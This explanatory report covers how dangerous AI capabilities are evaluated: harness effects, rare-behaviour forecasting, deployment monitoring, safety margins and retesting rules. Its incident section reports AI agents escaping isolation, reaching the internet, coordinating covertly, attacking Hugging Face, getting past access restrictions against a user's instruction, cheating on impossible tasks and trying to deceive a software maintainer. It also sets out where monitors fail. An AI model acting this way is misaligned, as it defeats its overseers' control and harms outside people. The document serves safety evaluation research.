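The largest recent example of a scaffolding effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of harmless puzzle games that tests whether a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and win it efficiently. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need. In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a test and passes information between the model and the task.

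ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, both published the same day. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it keeps its private reasoning between steps, and the software condenses long conversations to fit within the model's memory.

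| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $23,500 compared with $26,100. An evaluator who used the Standard harness and tried to compensate with more reasoning would have missed most of what the model could do.

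The gains from reasoning and scaffolding also can't simply be added together. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points on the Standard harness but less than one on the other harness, because the score there had almost no room to rise. More reasoning didn't always help, as Astra did worse on the Standard harness with low reasoning effort than with none.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirm that these features can make a large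 difference.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other harness to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The second measurement is usually more important for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an attacker would use whichever setup worked best.

Comparing models run on different harnesses, or scaffolds, can mislead. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Of the apparent 92-point improvement, about 55 points came from the change of model and 37 from the change of harness. A developer that compared a new model's dangerous capabilities with an old model's in this way could mistake a better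 harness for a better model, or miss a real improvement if the old model had the better harness.

### Which gains carry over to stronger models?

Evaluators can't apply a gain measured on one model to the next. Wei and colleagues' agent achieved a relative improvement of more than 40% from a baseline of 58%. A model that already solved 72% of the tasks could not improve by 40%, because its score would have to exceed 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, the better settings multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 2.9 and Astra's by only 1.6, but they added 25 points to Sol's score and 37 to Astra's. The stronger model's gain was therefore smaller as a ratio but larger in points. The two models also played different sets of games, which makes their gains harder to compare.

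Knowing why a technique raised one model's score makes it easier to predict how much it will help another. Removing refusals helps an attacker more when a model has strong refusals and strong underlying ability, so this gain is likely to grow with capability unless developers make refusals harder to remove. Training on a few successful examples should help most when a model has had little practice using tools. That may be why 33 examples helped Wei and colleagues' model, while 264 exercises made little difference to gpt-oss, which had already been trained extensively to use tools.

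A better scaffold helps when it gives a model something it lacks and can use. Astra could play the games well but lost track of its reasoning on the Standard harness. A weaker model might not have produced reasoning worth keeping, so a scaffold that preserved it might not have helped. Similarly, a tool that does little for today's model may help its successor a great deal, so evaluators have to recheck with each new generation of models any finding that a tool doesn't help.

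Extra attempts help most on tasks that a model can complete but often fails. They do nothing for tasks it can't do at all and add little on tasks it nearly always completes. A small improvement in the model may bring many tasks into the range where extra attempts help most. An increase in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% per attempt would be almost impossible to detect in an ordinary test, but it would raise the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts from about 10% to 26%.

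### Do developers already capture most of the gains?

The gap between a developer's score and what an attacker could achieve is plausibly small. Developers know their models better than anyone else, have more computing power than almost any attacker and already train heavily for skilled use of tools. Wallace and colleagues tried several further ways to improve gpt-oss at cybersecurity, including training on a stronger model's solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. The ARC-AGI-3 results also fit this view, because the low scores came from an outside organisation's harness and OpenAI was already using the better settings in its own products.

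If this is right, outsiders' tests with generic scaffolds and little time need the largest allowance for later modification, while a developer's own thorough test may come close to the most the model can do. A new model would then be a greater danger than a modified old one. In the gpt-oss study, o3 outperformed every modified version of gpt-oss on the cybersecurity tests.

But most of this evidence comes from a developer's tests of its own models. OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had a reason to prefer a small gain, although the effort it describes was substantial. It describes its scaffolds as basic, and it did not try anything as elaborate as the multi-agent systems that other researchers had found to improve performance. The model had also already been trained extensively, so the result is weak evidence about models from developers with smaller budgets, which others may be able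 to improve more.

The case is also weaker for computing power than for training, because a developer can search for the best training method and scaffold but can't run every attempt an attacker could pay for. The same study that found gains of at most four points from extra methods estimated that 367 attempts would bring gpt-oss to 75% on professional-level exercises. Tests also can't include improvements that nobody has invented yet.

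Developers could answer much of this question by publishing how the score changes as they increase the budget for attempts, rounds and further training, separately and together. Vaccaro and colleagues call for something similar in trials with people, where researchers would vary the scaffold, computing power and fine-tuning as well as access to the model. If the score levels off well before the budget runs out, the claim that little remains to gain is much more credible, at least for the methods tested. If the score is still rising at that point, it mainly reflects where the evaluators stopped, and any safety margin has to cover the further increase.

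## What can deployment reveal that tests miss?

Even evaluators who elicit a model's abilities well usually run it a few thousand times at most, under conditions they chose. After release, people may use it billions of times in ways nobody planned. A test can therefore miss a failure because it had too few trials. It can also miss one because it left out the conditions that cause the failure, and running more trials under the same conditions doesn't fix that.

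### Rare events at deployment volume

Kaur calculates that a behaviour occurring once in 100,000 uses has about a 95% chance of not appearing in 5,000 independent trials. In 100 million uses, it would occur about 1,000 times.

| True rate | Chance that 5,000 trials show nothing | Expected occurrences in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 10,000 |
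| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.5% | 100 |

If a behaviour never appears in 5,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 0.06%, which still allows for about 60,000 occurrences in 100 million uses. Whether that matters depends on the behaviour, since a company can tolerate 1,000 rude answers but perhaps not one usable set of instructions for a weapon.

Even when a test contains no failures, some prompts come closer to causing one than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences to forecast what will happen when a model receives many more prompts. The paper defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. Evaluators can estimate this probability by sampling many answers. For one specific answer, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities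 the model gives to each successive piece of text.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, describes three patterns that the top of a distribution can follow. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel pattern, which here gives

**−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−d)**

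The method fits the constants A and d to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extends the curve to larger n. Under this formula, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the elicitation probability Q is one in a million for the worst prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast for Q is 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no failures.

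### How good were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

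The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Because the probabilities were tiny, the average error in absolute terms was still less than two percentage points.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten. For safety decisions, a forecast that is too high is better than one that is too low. A smaller but more realistic experiment sampled whole answers and searched them for a key word. In that experiment, the top-ten method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

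A deployment can also be risky without any especially bad prompt. If each of a million prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, at least one such answer is almost certain.

The method has three main weaknesses. A forecast based on ten prompts can change a great deal if the evaluators draw a different test set. The researchers also checked deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, a range of three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six. Finally, the test prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, but real attackers adapt to the model's answers, which the simulated attackers did not do.

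Measuring the elicitation probabilities can take a lot of computation, and Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling to reduce it. Angell and colleagues have since used importance sampling to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that finds severe behaviour and estimates how often ordinary prompts would cause it. The researchers tried it on 12 models, but they studied excessive use of computing resources, so it is not yet clear how well the method works for dangerous capabilities.

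### Why a clean test sets no limit on different inputs

A model that gives harmful answers only in conversations of more than 50 messages would pass any number of single-message tests. If 40% of real conversations were that long, it could give harmful answers in up to 40% of real conversations. Kaur makes the general point that the inputs that cause harm can be almost absent from the test and still make up nearly all of real use, so finding no harm under one distribution of inputs sets no upper limit on the harm rate under another.

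To get a limit, evaluators need a linking assumption about how the two distributions differ. One version is

**Harm rate in use ≤ w × u + ε**

Here u is the upper bound from the test, and ε is the share of inputs in real use that the test could not have included. For all other inputs, w is the largest factor by which any kind is more common in use than in the test. After 520 clean prompts, u is 0.57%. If w is 5 and ε is 2%, the harm rate in use could be as high as 4.9%. More clean prompts would lower the first term, but the upper bound on the harm rate in use could not fall below 2%.

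Evaluators rarely know w or ε. Attackers make both larger, because they look for the inputs that work and then use them repeatedly.

Kaur compared two popular benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity was based on shared words and the other on meaning. On both measures, prompts within a benchmark were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries (about 0.18 compared with 0.06). The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real queries, so passing both does not show that a model is safe in ordinary conversations.

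Kaur acknowledges that this comparison provides little information about attackers. The sample represents ordinary use, and a benchmark of harmful requests should look different from ordinary use. The benchmark might closely resemble what attackers type, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check it against. A model may also respond differently to similarly worded requests. Kaur thinks collecting real attacks is more important than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

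Developers can narrow the gap between tests and deployment by testing on real conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which uses recent conversations with earlier models to predict how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a problem would become more or less common.

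Where a behaviour's frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, the method beat an estimate based on the previous model's record in 8 of 11 cases, and one based on deliberately difficult prompts in 4 of 4. Those counts are too small to prove much, since a fair coin tossed 11 times would land heads 8 or more times about 11% of the time. Stronger evidence for the method is that models showed signs of recognising its tests as tests about as often as they showed such signs in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

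This method assumes that next month's users will behave like last month's. That assumption is reasonable for everyday failures but weaker for a model with new abilities, which may attract new uses and attackers. The method is also less precise for very rare events. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, and it has looked at public chat data as a substitute.

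### A model that kept working

Three incidents in 2026 show how much test conditions can leave out. One occurred while OpenAI's staff were using a model, and the other two occurred during evaluations. None involved ordinary customers.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on hard problems without supervision for very long periods, and reports that limited internal use exposed failures that its evaluations had missed. Previous models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one case, the user told it to share its results only on an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. After about an hour, it got past the restrictions on outside access and published the results.

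The evaluations suited models that worked for shorter periods and gave up when blocked. In actual use, the model worked for hours or days and sometimes received conflicting instructions. More short trials would not have made up for this difference, because a 30-minute test will miss any behaviour that appears only after an hour. Even if the risk is a constant 1% per hour, the behaviour has only a 0.5% chance of appearing in a 30-minute trial, compared with about 50% in a three-day run.

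Evaluators could have varied the length of the run, whether the instructions conflicted, and whether the obvious route to the goal was blocked. They could have judged whole runs as well as single actions, because OpenAI found that a series of individually acceptable steps could lead to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the failures. It reports that improving results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures. It also replayed a small set of the earlier situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle new kinds of failure.

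### Agents that were supposed to be alone

The second incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

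Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 were those that found the shared message board and took part in it, so the 58% that joined is not an estimate of how many agents in general would attack a company if they could. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though they describe these tools as often unreliable.

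The evaluation also assumed that its tasks had solutions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. OpenAI adds that the main participants used an extremely large amount of reasoning.

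Evaluators could have used a copy of the environment with no connection to real systems to vary the number of agents running at once, the services they shared, the proportion of impossible tasks and the amount of reasoning allowed. They could also have given agents an acceptable way to report that a task seemed broken.

The incident also undermines any success rate calculated from these runs. The runs were not independent trials, because agents passed discoveries to one another and a single discovery could lead to hundreds of successes. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Testing agents in isolation would therefore have underestimated the group, and scores from communicating agents would overstate what one agent can do.

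### 122 runs on the live internet

In the third incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access, expecting them to use it to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to complete a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

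All 10 runs with unsanctioned action came from two models: Anthropic's Mythos 5, with 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 1 of 35. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of 10% to 36% for Mythos 5. The real uncertainty is greater because the runs were not fully independent. Some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online. The other five models took no unsanctioned action, but they had only 44 runs between them. A model that misbehaved 10% of the time would have a 39% chance of not doing so in nine runs, which is about how many each model had.

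Mistakes in some of the task instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules. These mistakes can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for earlier models.

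A planned experiment could separate these influences. Evaluators could run the same challenge with and without a valid solution, with and without explicit limits, and with no internet, a restricted connection or a simulated one. With 20 runs of each of the 12 combinations, they could compare 120 runs with explicit limits to 120 without them. AISI's 122 runs were designed to compare two simulated networks and can't be used to estimate how much each condition contributed.

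### Capability, opportunity and behaviour

It is tempting to read all three incidents as evidence that the models were more capable than anyone had thought. Some of the change was in what the models had access to and what they tended to do. The rate of harmful events is the product of three factors:

**Rate = opportunity × behaviour × capability**

Opportunity is the share of runs in which the model has the access it would need. Behaviour is the share of those runs in which it makes an attempt, and capability is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a model has the necessary access in 1% of runs, tries to use it in 10% of those and succeeds half the time. It then succeeds in 1 in 2,000 runs overall. If someone gives it access in every run, that rises to 1 in 20, although the model has not changed.

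If the isolation works, a test with no internet access gives the model no opportunity to act, so a clean result provides no evidence about its capability or behaviour. To measure capability, evaluators should ask the model directly to attempt the action in a sealed environment, so that they don't mistake a failure to try for an inability. To measure behaviour, they should leave the action possible but not ask for it. Opportunity depends on the model's surroundings, so security testers should measure it.

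After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can be more than 100 times lower with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the difference is in behaviour. This finding is reassuring for ChatGPT's customers, but much less so for anyone who runs the model with other instructions.

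The three factors can also affect one another. A persistent model makes more attempts and has more time to find a method that works, so a change in behaviour can look like a gain in capability. Earlier models often gave up before finding any weakness, so their failures don't show that they couldn't find one. The chance to communicate also made the ExploitGym agents more capable as a group.

These incidents are relevant to deployment because an agent with reduced safeguards can affect real systems even when only the developer's staff are using it. Internal use and large evaluations are therefore deployments too, and need their own risk assessment before they begin. The evaluators had removed safeguards that customers would have had, which is a good reason not to apply AISI's 10-in-122 figure to the public. AISI emphasises that its configurations are not commercially available, and it reports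 no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

### What monitoring can and cannot add

Monitoring real use helps with both gaps, since it covers actual conditions at actual volume. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 uses, a company that releases a model gradually has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in the first 300,000 uses, provided its monitors catch every case. If they catch half, it needs 600,000 uses for the same chance. The early users must also resemble the later ones. A company's own staff or trusted customers may not include any attackers.

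Monitoring can sometimes give a warning before the first failure. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and using their method to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. Because the forecast would use current prompts, differences between the test and real use would affect it less.

Monitors help only where they are running. OpenAI already monitored the private reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not do so in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic as a guide to future incidents, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this one. AISI noticed its own incident through general security monitoring three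 days after the unsanctioned activity began, and then stopped every run within an hour.

Someone also has to act on the warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and they allowed the cybersecurity evaluations to resume. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

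Such rules are hard to follow when harmful uses are rare, because most alerts will be false. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million uses are harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will raise 950 genuine alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 will be genuine. Reviewers could easily come to dismiss them all, and the monitor would still miss the other 50 harmful uses.

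A period with no detected incidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If a monitor catches only a tenth of harmful events, the upper bound on their true rate is ten times the bound on the rate of detected events. OpenAI wrote in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to its long-running model. Readers cannot turn that into an upper bound on the risk without knowing how much people used the model and what share of such events the monitors catch.

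For some dangers, monitoring comes too late or can't work at all. A company can see a user's questions about a pathogen but not what happens in the user's laboratory. It can suspend an account after the model gives a harmful answer, but the user keeps the answer. If the company has published the model's weights, it can't see how people use their own copies.

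## When must a changed model be tested again, and against what limit?

Monitoring reveals some dangers too late, so before release a developer has to leave a safety margin for later changes. This margin is the gap between the tested limit and the threshold. The developer has to test again when those changes may have used it up.

### Turning a possible gain into a limit

Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate, and evaluators think later modification could multiply the success rate by up to 1.4. The tested rate must be below 50% divided by 1.4, or about 36%. Evaluators should compare this limit with the upper confidence bound, because the measured rate may be low by luck. With 30 trials, a model can succeed up to 10 times and still have a 95% upper bound below 50%. The bound stays below 36% only if the model succeeds 6 times or fewer.

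The margin makes safe models harder to clear. A model with a true success rate of 20% would pass the 30-trial test 97% of the time without the margin but 61% with it. The effect is much larger for a model closer to the limit. If the true rate is 30%, about 40 trials give an 80% chance of showing that it is below 50%, but about 420 are needed for the same chance of showing that it is below 36%.

The multiplier of 1.4 matches the gain that Wei and colleagues achieved with 8 hours on one processor, when they raised an agent's success rate from 58% to 81%. The same result can also justify stricter limits. The agent gained 23 percentage points, and subtracting 23 from 50 gives a limit of 27%. Its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose by a factor of 3.1, which gives a limit of 24%. One experiment isn't enough to tell which of these measures carries over to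 another model, so a cautious evaluator would use the lowest limit. An attacker with a larger budget might also gain more.

Developers have found it hard to put a number on the margin. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped a sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It asked for informal estimates of future gains instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) calls for "appropriate safety margins" but gives no size. Its example is treating a model as over a threshold when OpenAI can't rule that out. This addresses doubt about the current model, but a developer would still need to allow for later gains. The EU's code of practice lists such gains and weak elicitation as reasons for a margin, but leaves the size to the developer.

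### When the tested rate is zero

Multiplying the measured success rate doesn't work when the model never succeeds, because any multiple of zero is zero. Multiplying the upper bound instead avoids the zero but is still unjustified, because the 1.4 came from an agent that already solved more than half of its tasks. After 30 failures and no successes, the bound is 9.5%, and 1.4 times that is 13%, well below the 50% threshold. But a model that never succeeds may be refusing or may lack one essential tool, and removing that obstacle could raise its success rate from zero to almost anything. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, went from zero to above the expert baseline on one set of biology questions once it stopped refusing.

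Evaluators can avoid the multiplier by testing a deliberately strengthened version:

1. They train the model to stop refusing, train it in the dangerous subject and give it the best tools available.
2. They allow as many attempts per task as a realistic attacker could afford.
3. They compare the upper confidence bound for this version directly with the threshold.

If the released model fails all 30 trials but the strengthened version succeeds in 12, the evaluators can't clear the released model at a 50% threshold. They would have cleared it easily using the multiplier.

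The strengthening may fail, for example because the training set was poorly chosen. Evaluators should check that the same procedure raises scores on a similar but harmless task where they know improvement is possible. They still need some margin for methods they didn't try or that nobody has invented yet, but it can be smaller because it no longer has to cover the gains they have already measured.

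### What now triggers a new assessment

From October 2024, Anthropic planned a full assessment after either of two triggers that its staff could calculate, a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training. Version 3.4 of its policy, effective since July 2026, has neither. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A model used only inside the company needs an analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

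OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new frontier models, smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains, and major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI planned to combine cheap, scalable tests with less frequent "deep dives". OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A retesting trigger based only on training compute could miss such improvements.

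In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds that the company evaluates both the model and its safeguards during research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Testing during development had already proved useful with Astra, when a few days of internal evaluations changed OpenAI's view of the model before release.

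Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a further risk assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The EU code requires an updated report when the developer has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance because of further training, new tools, more computing power or a serious incident. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must also explain how they decide which modifications are substantial.

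| Framework or law | Change that triggers action | Regular schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly more capable public model, or significantly riskier internal one | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New frontier model, major change in access, or update with unexpectedly large gains | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | No fixed interval |
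| EU code of practice | Case for accepting the risks materially weakened | At least every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Yearly review of the framework |

These rules differ, and Anthropic's and California's call for published analyses or reports without specifying which tests a developer has to run. Most of the triggers also depend on a judgment that capability has changed, which a developer can't make reliably without testing. Developers therefore need a set of screening tests cheap enough to run on every version, with a threshold score that automatically triggers a full evaluation. They should set the threshold before they see the new version's score.

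Triggers tied to a new version also miss changes outside the model, such as better tools. If a customer builds a much better scaffold for a model that Anthropic released a year ago, these triggers don't require a new analysis because the model hasn't changed. Testing on a regular schedule can catch this, provided that evaluators retest the old model with current tools. The EU code's trigger is the broadest of the five because it covers changes in tools and computing power as well as in the model.

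One useful feature of Anthropic's comparison is that it measures a new model against every model with a published analysis, so several small updates without an analysis can together count as a significant change.

A safety margin can also determine how long a test result stays valid. Suppose the tested limit is 36%, the latest upper bound is 20%, and outside improvements multiply the achievable success rate by 1.1 each month. The rate can grow by a factor of about 1.8 before it reaches the limit, which would take about six months. The monthly growth rate here is a guess, but a developer could estimate it by retesting one fixed model with newer scaffolds. The limit already leaves room for the full multiplier of 1.4, so the developer should retest before the six months are up, even if the model's weights stay the same.

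### How the frameworks scored in 2025

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities may arise unexpectedly, and that companies may need new safeguards when scaffolds improve, even if the model's own capabilities stay the same.

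The frameworks scored poorly in both areas that cover these points, though each area also includes many other criteria. The median score was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, and 21% for risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring against them. A company that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 39% in the first area and 54% in the second. The 39% suggests that companies had few good examples of risk analysis to copy. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

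The grades cover only written commitments, so a company gets no credit for testing more often than it promises. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026. The criticism of discretionary language still applies, because a trigger such as "significantly more capable" leaves the decision to the company, which is therefore unlikely to violate it. This discretion matters more now that some of the promises have legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

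### Has the new version changed?

In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later checkpoint (a saved version of the model) finished it in 6 of 10. The success rate doubled, but the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is about 0.37. The approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60.

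If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a one-sided test with 10 runs per version would detect the change only about a quarter of the time. The usual approximation for the number of runs needed per version is

**n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two versions. If the rates are 30% and 60%, the formula gives n = 31 for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Fisher's test needs about 40 runs per version for the same power, or about 50 if the test is two-sided. For 95% power, even the approximate formula gives 55 runs per version.

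Showing that a model's success rate hasn't risen much takes many runs. If both versions succeed 30% of the time, evaluators need about 260 runs of each for an 80% chance of showing that the rate has risen by less than 10 points. With a fixed threshold of 50%, they could skip this comparison for Mythos Preview, because both versions would fail. The upper bounds on their success rates are 61% for the older version and 85% for the newer one.

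When evaluators do need a comparison, they can make it more precise by giving both versions the same tasks. In an earlier example, an old version succeeded in 20 of 100 trials and a new one in 26, and the 90% interval for the change ran from −4 to 16 points. Suppose these were 100 tasks that both versions attempted once each. Most tasks that are hard for one version will be hard for the other, so evaluators can ignore the tasks on which the results agree and count those on which they differ. If the new version succeeds on g tasks that the old one failed, and fails on l tasks that the old one completed, the change is (g − l)/n and its standard error is

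**√[g + l − (g − l)²/n] / n**

Suppose both versions of a model take the same 100 tasks. If the changed version solves 7 tasks that the original failed and fails 1 that the original solved, its score rises by 6 points, with a 90% interval from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. If it gains 18 tasks and loses 12, the rise is also 6 points, but using the same tasks for both versions adds hardly any precision. This paired design helps more when the two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

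Pairing wouldn't have helped much with Mythos Preview, because all 10 runs of each version were attempts at the same simulated attack. Pairing also works only if both versions are tested under the same conditions, including the same scaffold and budget. Evaluators should then test the new version separately with whatever setup works best. If old tasks may have leaked into the new version's training data, evaluators should include some fresh tasks. A rise on the old tasks but not on the fresh ones would suggest that the answers were in its training data.

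### One error limit for many versions

A developer that limits the chance of a false clearance to 5% per test may still make one after repeated tests. If ten successive versions are exactly at the threshold and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Versions exactly at the threshold are the worst case because more dangerous versions pass less often, and clearing a version below the threshold isn't a false clearance.

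The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because evaluators who reuse the same tasks are likely to repeat the same mistakes. For example, a scaffold that fails to elicit a capability from one version may fail to elicit it from all ten. At least one false clearance is then less likely than if the errors were independent, but several in a row are more likely.

A developer can limit the overall risk of a false clearance by setting an error budget. If it wants at most a 5% chance of any false clearance in ten versions, it can allow 0.5% for each. But it has to know the number of versions in advance, and the budget is used up after the tenth. Another rule gives the i-th version a share of 1/[i(i + 1)] of the budget. These shares (one half, one sixth, one twelfth and so on) never add up to more than the whole budget, however many versions there are.

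The table shows how many straight failures each version would need if the threshold were a 5% success rate and the total budget 5%.

| Version | Equal shares for ten versions | Shrinking shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 104 | 72 |
| 2nd | 104 | 94 |
| 5th | 104 | 125 |
| 10th | 104 | 151 |
| 20th | No budget left | 177 |

A single test at the 5% level needs 59 trials, all failures, and even the twentieth version needs only three times as many. The larger drawback is that false alarms become more common. A model with a true success rate of 1% would pass the 59-trial test 55% of the time, but it would pass a 177-trial test that also allows no successes only 17% of the time. The developer could reduce these false alarms by running more trials and allowing a few successes.

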